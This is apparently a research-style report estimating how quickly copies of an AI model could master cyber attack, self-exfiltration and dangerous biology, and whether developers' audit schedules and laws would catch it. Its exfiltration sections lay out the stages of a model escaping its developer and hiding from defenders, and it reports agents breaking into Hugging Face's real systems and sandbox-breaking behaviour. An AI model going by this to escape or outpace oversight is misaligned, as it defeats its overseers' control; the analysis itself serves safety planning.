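Many exercises are also short. In the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) main set of cyber tests, the longest task takes a human expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Short attempts keep each round of training short, which reduces the total training time because the rounds can't overlap.

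Attacks on whole networks take much longer. On AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attempt, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). If each update required attempts of that length, 200 updates would take more than four months. With 1,000 attempts per update, the training would cost about $34 million. A company in a hurry would do most of the training on short exercises and save whole networks for testing.

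A model that practises on 30,000 copies of the same network, though, may learn little about any other. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. A company that relied on people to build its targets might spend longer building them than training the model. It could instead have agents build them, or use real products. The security company Irregular already tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and a program can still verify success.

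### The measured pace

AISI grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years. In 2023 the best models could occasionally do apprentice-level work, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Even so, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* that year put the best models' average success on apprentice-level tasks at only 50%.

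The results since then are harder to discount:

| When | Model | Result in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Best available | Under 9% of apprentice-level tasks |
| 2025 | Best available | About 50% of apprentice-level tasks, and the first success at expert level |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 73% of expert-level tasks, and 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step network attack |
| May 2026 | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts at the same attack |
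| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts at Zero Energy |

The 32-step attack, which would take people about 20 hours, runs on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that nobody defends this network and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore applies to weakly defended systems where the attacker already has access.

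AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long they take an expert. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Part of the drop is because the first estimate goes back to 2023, while the second starts with the reasoning models of late 2024. The newest models were ahead of even the faster trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised this to less than an hour by May 2026, but by then Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the tasks that take eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to measure the new pace, and AISI doesn't claim to know whether it will last.

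Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than The Last Ones. It has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models had their cyber safeguards switched off.

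The test was still easier than a real attack in important ways. The network had automatic protection but no security team, and its software lacked the latest fixes. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. But AISI also used a limited budget and gave the models no human help. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

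### Why a low score can rise suddenly

Long attacks punish small weaknesses. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has the same chance $p$ of success, and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then $p^{32}$:

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would fail ten attempts in a row about 70% of the time. Its developer could then honestly report that it had never completed the attack, although modest further training might enable it to do so. On the same assumptions, the model would go from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 if its reliability per step rose from just 96.3% to 98.4%.

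The formula ignores that models can retry a failed step and that some steps are harder than others, but its estimate is reasonably close here. It implies that a model with a 30% chance of finishing would complete 18 steps on average, and AISI measured an average of 22 for Claude Mythos Preview. The average number of steps is therefore a better warning than the number of complete attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test, averaged 16.

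### Successive models and a single model that practises

The AISI results mostly compare one model with the next, so they don't measure learning time directly. Between two models, a developer may change the network's size, the training data and the training method, while spending most of its effort on skills other than cyber attack. If it had concentrated on cyber attack, it might have reached the same score sooner. But if the later model scored higher because its first training run was larger, the older model might never have matched it, however much it practised.

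AISI has come closest to measuring how much a focused effort can raise a fixed model's performance. Its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, without changing the weights. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved system also needed only 13% as many tokens as AISI's unimproved version to reach a 25% success rate. A few people did this work (AISI doesn't say how many), and thousands of copies could try many more variations in the same time. But the copies would probably run out of improvements fairly soon, since better tools can only bring out skill that the weights already support.

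The two results for Claude Mythos Preview are weaker evidence. The newer version was a later checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved after more training, and AISI concludes that large gains don't always require a new model. But with ten attempts each, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The newer version also solved a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never solved, so the improvement is probably real. AISI doesn't say what training took place between the two versions.

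In an OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). On Zero Energy, the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's results eleven weeks after it rated GPT-6 Astra. The version number suggests that OpenAI built GPT-6.2 by training GPT-6 further, but that is only a guess. If it's right, post-training can produce a large gain in less than three months, even when cyber attack is one of many skills the company is working on.

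### Did developers train for this?

How much a focused effort could speed up learning depends a good deal on whether developers taught their models to attack networks or the skill came from general progress in programming. If they taught it, the published pace already reflects a focused effort, and a new one might not go much faster. If the skill came from general progress, a company that trains for it directly may find many easy gains. In that case, a developer also couldn't keep a model below the threshold just by leaving cyber exercises out of its training.

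The main evidence for general progress is that models' software and cyber skills have grown at almost the same pace. AISI calculates from METR's tests that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own estimate for cyber tasks is 4.7 months. This is suggestive, but training models for both skills would produce the same pattern. Many cyber tasks also involve reading and writing code, so one would expect the two trends to be close.

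Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show which cyber skills improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short exercises in finding and using flaws | 85% | 100% |
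| Short exercises in evasion | 51% | 52% |

The model became much better at finding flaws in software, which is close to ordinary programming, and no better at evasion. That would fit either general progress in programming or training aimed at finding flaws, which a company might do to build defensive products. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra whether the model's training included cyber exercises. The evidence points more towards general progress but isn't conclusive. Apart from OpenAI's fine-tuning of its open-weight model gpt-oss, developers have published little about what targeted training can add.

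In the same table, GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy, medium and hard, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A developer that estimates its safety margin from the difficulty of the tasks its model can do might be relying on labels that poorly predict the model's performance.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, for cyber attack. On 1 September it ruled that the model had reached that level, so OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked the ability. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were rated High. OpenAI first released a model with that rating in February, so the move from High to Critical took about seven months.

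A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a standard test of exploiting known flaws, and the model scored 100%. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then watched it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

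In November OpenAI extended the Critical rating to both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models. The smaller model's rating matters because a company could probably run several copies of it for each copy of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI charges a quarter as much for GPT-6.2 Sol, though prices are an imperfect guide to computing costs. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 50.5% on the browser test, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and well above GPT-6 Astra's.

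Irregular's conclusion sounds more cautious. It found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 also left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, whose threshold requires success against many well-defended systems, not all. But the claim that a model can't carry out such attacks may still be true for the best-protected targets, so a developer that wants to keep making inability arguments will have to say which targets it means.

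### The parts of exfiltration

To copy itself out of a company and keep running, a model would need to get its weights past the company's security, obtain computers elsewhere, and keep its new hosts from shutting it down. Tests often group these skills under "self-replication", and developers and testers have measured them only in simplified form.

AISI's self-replication tests cover all of these stages. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These two models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set themselves up on new computers and keep their access. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of the three stages would complete all three only 22% of the time, even if nobody tried to stop it.

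Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported a faster rise on its own self-replication test, from 6% to 81% in one year. Its testers supplied the targets and defended them only weakly. Both sets of figures compare successive models, so they have the same limits as the cyber results. They are good evidence that models are quickly acquiring the separate skills, but only weak evidence that a model could combine them against a company watching for it.

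The cyber ranges provide better evidence about the first stage than the self-replication tests do. AISI regards the unintended head start on Zero Energy as a flaw and plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network. An inside start is more realistic for exfiltration, since a model in internal deployment already works on the company's systems. It would usually also have some legitimate access, whereas the models on Zero Energy had no login details.

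Staying hidden looks like the weakest skill. GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher on evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Zero Energy had no security team to hide from. METR's finding in early 2026 that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them robust also suggests this weakness. These limits may not last, because evasion exercises can also be scored automatically and nobody has shown that the skill is especially hard to train.

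### When practice has to happen on the real network

Even a model that has practised on thousands of simulated networks would have to learn how a particular company's network works to break into it. Each network has its own mix of old and new software, security products, user accounts and staff habits. Most organisations also depend on cloud services, which Zero Energy left out.

The company could build a replica of its network and let copies practise on it safely. An outsider would have to do without one or make a poor imitation. A model working inside the company might learn a lot about the systems from its ordinary work, but it would have trouble practising an attack without leaving traces.

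On the live network, extra copies can hurt the attacker more than they help. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, a hundred attempts have only a 0.6% chance of all going unnoticed. Once defenders notice one attempt, they can close the security gap it used, and copies with the same weights are likely to have relied on the same gap. Attempts also have to run one after another if each depends on what the last one revealed. So much of the learning that needs the real target has to happen in sequence, and whether it takes three weeks or three years would depend mostly on the defenders.

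This is reassuring only when somebody is watching. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems while working on a cyber test. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British business networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him warning against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

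### What copies do for defenders

Defenders can use the same copies and, unlike attackers, are allowed to practise on the real network. They know what it contains, can test a replica as often as they like and don't have to hide. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers tried this on a small scale, using leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform.

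Testing needn't be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, an organisation could test a network of that size every day for about $61,000 a year. A large company would pay far more, but could save money by testing only what had changed.

Defenders, however, also have to repair the flaws they find without breaking the services that depend on them, and this often takes much longer than the search. The NCSC wants organisations to fix flaws within hours and to take old systems offline if nobody can fix or monitor them. Defenders have to deal with every important flaw because an attacker needs only one that is still open. Many new discoveries at once could therefore help attackers for a while, even if everyone has the same model.

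Not everyone has the same model. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It tightened the default limits for GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that this would hold back some legitimate security research. Those limits give defenders time, but perhaps not much. AISI found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only four to seven months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Once such models are available, defenders can no longer count on a company's safeguards to keep those abilities from attackers.

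### How long a focused effort would take

Suppose a company starts with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which programs well but fails every attempt at Zero Energy, and wants it to solve similar ranges reliably. If 200 updates are enough and each round takes an hour, training takes just over eight days. Preparing exercises, testing the model and correcting a mistake or two might bring the total to three weeks. With 800 updates and three-hour rounds, training alone takes 100 days.

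Published results show slower progress. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months, and about seven months also passed between a model first finishing The Last Ones and AISI testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. A company that concentrated on this one skill should usually be able to progress faster.

| Goal | Plausible learning time |
|---|---|
| A modest gain from better tools, with the same weights | About two weeks |
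| Reliable success on a hardened practice network that nobody is watching | Three weeks to seven months, most likely one to three months |
| The separate skills of exfiltration, against weak defences | One month to a year |
| Undetected exfiltration from a well-monitored company | No figure that the evidence supports |

Only the first row is based on a direct measurement. The range for exfiltration is wider because exfiltration involves more kinds of skill, and models have been weakest at the later stages. The upper end of that range is one year, which is how long the success rate in Palisade's tests took to rise from 6% to 81%.

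These estimates assume that the company directs the effort openly and gives it perhaps a tenth of its agents and enough chips to update the weights. A secret effort should take longer. The estimates don't depend on having 30,000 copies. In the mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues, increasing the batch size helped less beyond about 8,000 attempts per update, and 3,600 agents making one-hour attempts would supply nearly half that many each hour.

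The estimates also assume that agents can produce enough varied targets, and that skill on short exercises carries over to long attacks. If that skill doesn't carry over, the company has to train on whole networks, and each round takes most of a day instead of an hour. The most doubtful assumption is that the starting model has the potential to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol may have needed a better first training run, in which case the company would have to wait for its next model, however many copies of the old one practised.

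## How fast could copies master dangerous biology?

Copies of a model could learn what people have written about dangerous biology within days or weeks, if they hadn't already learned it in earlier training. Laboratory work is much harder to speed up. A company can give every agent its own copy of a computer network to attack, but it can't copy a laboratory, and cells take as long to grow for 30,000 agents as for one. Computational design falls between reading and laboratory work. Researchers use software to predict, for example, how a protein will behave before anyone makes it, and copies can speed this up a good deal until somebody has to run an experiment.

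### Knowledge from text

The leading models have already done most of this learning. People with doctorates scored 38% on average on AISI's open-ended biology questions. Models overtook them in 2024, and by late 2025 the best model's score was up to 60% higher than theirs. The gap was wider in troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment went wrong. Experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, at a little over 80%. A model can also write a detailed laboratory plan in seconds, while an expert needs several hours.

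A developer could try to keep this knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents containing terms linked to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed just over 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects but knew much less about the dangerous ones, and they scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests.

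They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 updates. A person reading 500 tokens a minute would need about 10,000 hours, or five working years, to read that text. The models trained on it in about 17 hours on two chips and still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred updates.

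This is good evidence that a model without the basic knowledge can't recover it overnight, but much weaker evidence that a well-equipped company would need a long time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 updates is not many and that a longer run would cost little more. Ten times as many updates would take about a week on the same two chips. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. But a developer that has filtered its own training data has already found much of the relevant text, and $200,000 is a small sum for a large developer.

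The filter also did nothing to stop a model from using what it could look up. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. An agent with a search tool may therefore not need to relearn anything. (If the passage is public, a person could find it too, so the model adds less to the danger.)

The models were small, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice. On the original version of one test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues used only the questions harder to guess. Larger models might relearn the material faster.

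### Computational design

Design is partly programming, which agents are good at. AISI found that agents with search tools and scientific software could cut the time for one common design job from weeks to days. In 2025 the agents still couldn't finish it alone, because they made mistakes such as putting the parts together in the wrong order.

Agents can also run, and help to build, specialised biological models, which predict the shape or behaviour of molecules. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, says these models are often much easier to build than a leading language model. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build one that matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. Agents could probably shorten that time. In a small trial by Righetti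 and colleagues, a coding agent did most of the work of retraining a biological model in a weekend.

Righetti and colleagues think a lack of data may strongly limit how fast copies of an AI model could master dangerous biology, though they are unsure and expect the limit to vary from problem to problem. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. More copies could lower the training cost, or gather results now scattered across published papers, but reasoning alone can't give them measurements that nobody has made.

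Designs are also harder to score than cyber exercises, because a program can only predict whether a molecule will work. Agents that practise against such predictions will sometimes find designs that score well but fail in the laboratory. Where the predictions are accurate, copies could make a lot of progress in weeks. Otherwise, they soon need experiments to find out which designs work.

### Twenty rounds of experiments

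Suppose a project needs twenty rounds of experiments, and each round takes two weeks and depends on the result of the one before. The project takes forty weeks whether it uses one copy or 30,000. If people used to spend one day of each round reading the results and planning the next, copies could do that in minutes, but this would save less than three weeks in total.

Better planning could save more time by reducing the number of rounds. Halving it would shorten the project from forty weeks to twenty. One way to do this is to run experiments at the same time that people would have run in sequence. Suppose only one of a million candidates works, and each experiment can rule out half of the remaining candidates. Finding the right one takes twenty experiments. Choosing each experiment after seeing the last result would take forty weeks, but a planner who could specify all twenty in advance could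 run them together and finish in two. Real projects rarely allow this, because researchers often don't know what to test next until they have seen a surprising result.

So a lot depends on how well a model can predict results. Anthropic (2026) tests this in protein engineering, a harmless field with many medical uses. The model sees laboratory results for one set of proteins from a real project and must rank a new set by how promising they are. Claude Mythos 5 scored 48.2%, Claude Opus 5 scored 48.0%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 reached 49.3% in September 2026. Scores for inventing new proteins rose faster, from 40.4% for Mythos 5 to 46.0% for Mythos 5.1, but a program grades those designs and nobody makes the proteins. General progress therefore seems to be improving models' ideas faster than their ability to predict which ones will work, and better prediction is what reduces the number of laboratory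 rounds. A company that trained a model directly on laboratory results might get better predictions.

### What happened when novices tried

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that stand in for skilled work with viruses. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time, with the safety filters switched off.

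Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, so this result can't show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, and with rates this low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

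After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have had no effect or even slightly lowered the chance of success, but it probably didn't triple it. More of the people with AI also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they succeeded about six days sooner in the task of keeping cells alive and growing.

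More than half of the novices without AI completed that task, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected for work thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Video may convey some of what written instructions leave out. If so, tacit knowledge was already a smaller barrier than many people thought, even without AI.

Each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, not much more than the minimum of 100 hours needed to become reasonably proficient in a difficult skill. The results could be quite different with more time or newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst case. Their study also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder.

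AISI thinks models are more useful. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and didn't find it. AISI's pattern could also arise because keen participants ask more questions and work harder.

### Novice uplift and a model's own mastery

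The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Uplift is a poor guide to what the model itself can do, because it also depends on how well people use the model. The participants often didn't know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. A model that gives novices little help could still be very useful to a trained biologist.

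Conversely, a model with no deep understanding could help a novice a lot just by reminding them of the next step.

Uplift and mastery would also improve at different speeds. To train a model to instruct novices, a company would have to find out whether the novices succeeded. If each round of training needed a new group of novices for eight weeks, six rounds would take most of a year, and extra copies of the model wouldn't shorten that time. The copies could practise on simulated students, but simulated students couldn't do the physical work, which the novices in the trial had to do by hand. To master laboratory work itself, the model would need some way to handle the materials.

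### Automated laboratories

An AI model could run experiments through an automated laboratory, where robots follow instructions from software. Training the shared weights on the results could then let every copy learn from every experiment.

Robots could shorten each round, but only the part that consists of waiting for people. Suppose that nine of the fourteen days in the earlier example are growing time, and that staff spend the other five preparing, measuring and planning. If robots and agents cut those five days to almost nothing, the project speeds up as follows:

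| | Twenty rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work (14 days a round) | 40 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Robots and agents do it (9 days a round) | 26 weeks | 13 weeks |

The large improvement from 40 weeks to 13 is based on invented numbers, and the split between growing time and working time must vary a great deal. Where most of a round is growing time, robots will barely shorten it. They might still help by running many more experiments in each round, which gives the planner more information and may reduce the number of rounds.

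So far, the results from harmless fields mostly concern planning. Righetti and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which agents built the software used to design working nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and early cases from 2026 in which an AI system chose the experiments and people carried them out. They say full automation of the physical work may become possible. None of this shows how much calendar time a robotic laboratory would save, or whether robots could handle the unexpected problems that stopped most of the novices.

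A laboratory is also harder to hide than a training run, because its robots need materials that somebody has to supply. Righetti and colleagues want governments to require screening of synthetic DNA orders and to oversee laboratories that take remote orders, because these controls are harder to get around with agents than purely digital safeguards are. Current screening misses some novel designs, but an insider or a model trying to learn in secret would probably still have a harder time with biology than with cyber attack.

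Even with good robots, one demanding project could take three months or more. Mastering laboratory work in general would take many projects. A company could run some in parallel, but the whole effort would probably take years.

### The finding that still stands

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not.

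The first of these decisions is a precaution. Anthropic said of Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, so the decision doesn't contradict the modest uplift that Hong and colleagues found with older models. It does mean that Anthropic now relies on safeguards for known weapons, rather than on the model's inability to help.

Anthropic still makes an inability claim for novel weapons. Its experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise missed. Anthropic had also judged Opus 5 to be below CB-2 in July and Mythos 5.2 to be below it in November. Each of these findings had to hold for at most a couple of months before Anthropic tested a stronger model.

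The November results show the model saving experts more work than before, but not yet leading them to a plan that would succeed. According to passages from Anthropic's report quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario with the model. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, up from 8.4 days with Opus 5.5, an increase of almost 80% in about seven weeks. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

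If the model lacks judgement, running many copies may be a slow way to supply it. No program can score a research plan for good judgement, and agents have done badly at research without a score. A company that wanted a better model for drug research, for example, could pay experts to grade its plans. If 100 experts each graded four plans a day, 200 training updates with 64 plans each would take 32 working days. Running more copies would not shorten that time, because the experts could not grade any faster. The model would also be learning what experts find convincing, and only experiments can confirm whether the plans work.

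Slow experiments offer less protection than one might expect, though, because the threshold doesn't require the model to do laboratory work. A team with its own laboratory could run the experiments. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded the threshold in 2026, and a model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it sounds harder to reach than the old threshold, which referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. If it is, the new wording may partly explain why the finding has lasted as long as it has.

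Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2, but it still restricts the model's help with biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the newest model, whose public version blocks most biology research tasks while approved organisations can apply for fuller access. These restrictions limit what customers can do with a model, but not how fast Anthropic could teach it more.

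HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has postponed the first large training run of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. If better scientific judgement requires a new base model, the finding should hold into 2027. But in late 2026, a day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI research, based on what it expects from future models, so it can no longer assume that its models' skill in biology will keep growing at the same pace.

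Nobody outside Anthropic can say how far Mythos 5.2 is from CB-2. Thezvi agrees that the model is below it, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have led it to a different conclusion. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber attack in about seven months, helped by automatic scoring. Without such scoring, progress towards CB-2 could easily take two or three times as long. But a careful developer wouldn't count on much more than six months, because a skill that only experts can judge may improve for some time before they notice.

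## Does the learning time fit between two audits?

Audits at fixed intervals can protect against a new dangerous skill only if the model takes longer to learn it than the company takes to find it and respond. In the worst case, a focused effort starts the day after an audit. Nobody tests the model again until the next audit, the testing takes some time, and so does putting safeguards in place. If the audit interval is $A$ days, the evaluation takes $E$ days and the response takes $R$ days, the learning time $L$ must satisfy

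$$L > A + E + R.$$

With quarterly audits and two weeks each for testing and response, the safeguards that follow an audit are ready $90 + 14 + 14 = 118$ days after the previous audit began. If copies of a model can learn a skill in the first 28 days, they will have it 62 days before the next audit begins and 90 days before the safeguards are ready.

If efforts start at random times rather than at the worst moment, the average wait for an audit is 45 days and the average total is still 73 days. More frequent audits wouldn't be enough on their own. A company that started an audit every day would still need up to 29 days to find the skill and respond, one day more than the model needs to learn it. To cope with a four-week learning time, the company also has to speed up the testing or the response.

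The condition is also too generous in one way. An audit on day 20 of a 28-day effort would find the model still below the threshold and might pass the model. To raise the alarm in time, auditors have to find the effort itself, for example in the records of training runs, or test for an easier warning level that the model reaches first. If they rely on a warning level, the condition should count only the time the model takes to get from that level to the dangerous one. This could be much shorter than the full learning time, since learning often starts slowly and then speeds up. For example, a model might need 120 days to learn a skill, which is longer than 118, but spend the first 80 below the warning level. That would leave only 40 days between the warning level and the dangerous one.

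Copies would most likely need one to three months to learn to break into hardened practice networks, so quarterly audits would come too late. For novel biological weapons, a careful developer might count on having about six months, so quarterly audits would be frequent enough. Half-yearly audits would be too infrequent, because the total would be about 211 days, which is longer than six months.

### The intervals that companies and laws set

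Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the clearest timetable. Under the version that took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly released models, but it covers an internal model only if the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). The report describes the models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model changes the day after that date, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report covers the change.

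If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds than the models it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis sooner, within 30 days. But the 30 days start with Anthropic's determination, so the rule doesn't help if nobody has noticed the change. The rule for internal models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which do count when Anthropic releases a model to the public. If an internal model became much better only at biology, it's unclear whether Anthropic would have to report on it before release. Anthropic acknowledges in the same policy that automated AI research could make all these threats "develop very quickly".

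OpenAI's rules depend mostly on events. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company complies with new laws. It covers internal use only when a model might get around human oversight. In November OpenAI described a stricter arrangement, in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before release.

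Event-based rules can trigger a review sooner than a fixed schedule would, but only if somebody recognises the event. A model that keeps improving during internal deployment doesn't enter a new stage, so a review at the start of each stage could miss the improvement. The rules may also change soon. OpenAI said in August that it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

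Some governments have set timetables too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also submit summaries of these assessments every quarter (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). But the developers write the assessments themselves, and the law doesn't specify what they must disclose about internal deployments. Charnock and colleagues also list New York's RAISE Act among the new laws that require regular private reports to regulators.

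The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or test other models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under the EU rules, to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do.

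Lawyers haven't settled whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out the arguments. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, and that could include a company's own use. But it exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and a developer might claim this exemption for a model that only helps build other models.

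| Rule | When a check is due | Set by | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months | Date | Only models with notably greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| Anthropic: analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of finding notably greater risks | Event | Yes, for the same two kinds of risk |
| Anthropic: outside review of procedures | About once a year | Date | Checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures |
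| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Safeguards before deployment at High, during development at Critical | Event | At Critical |
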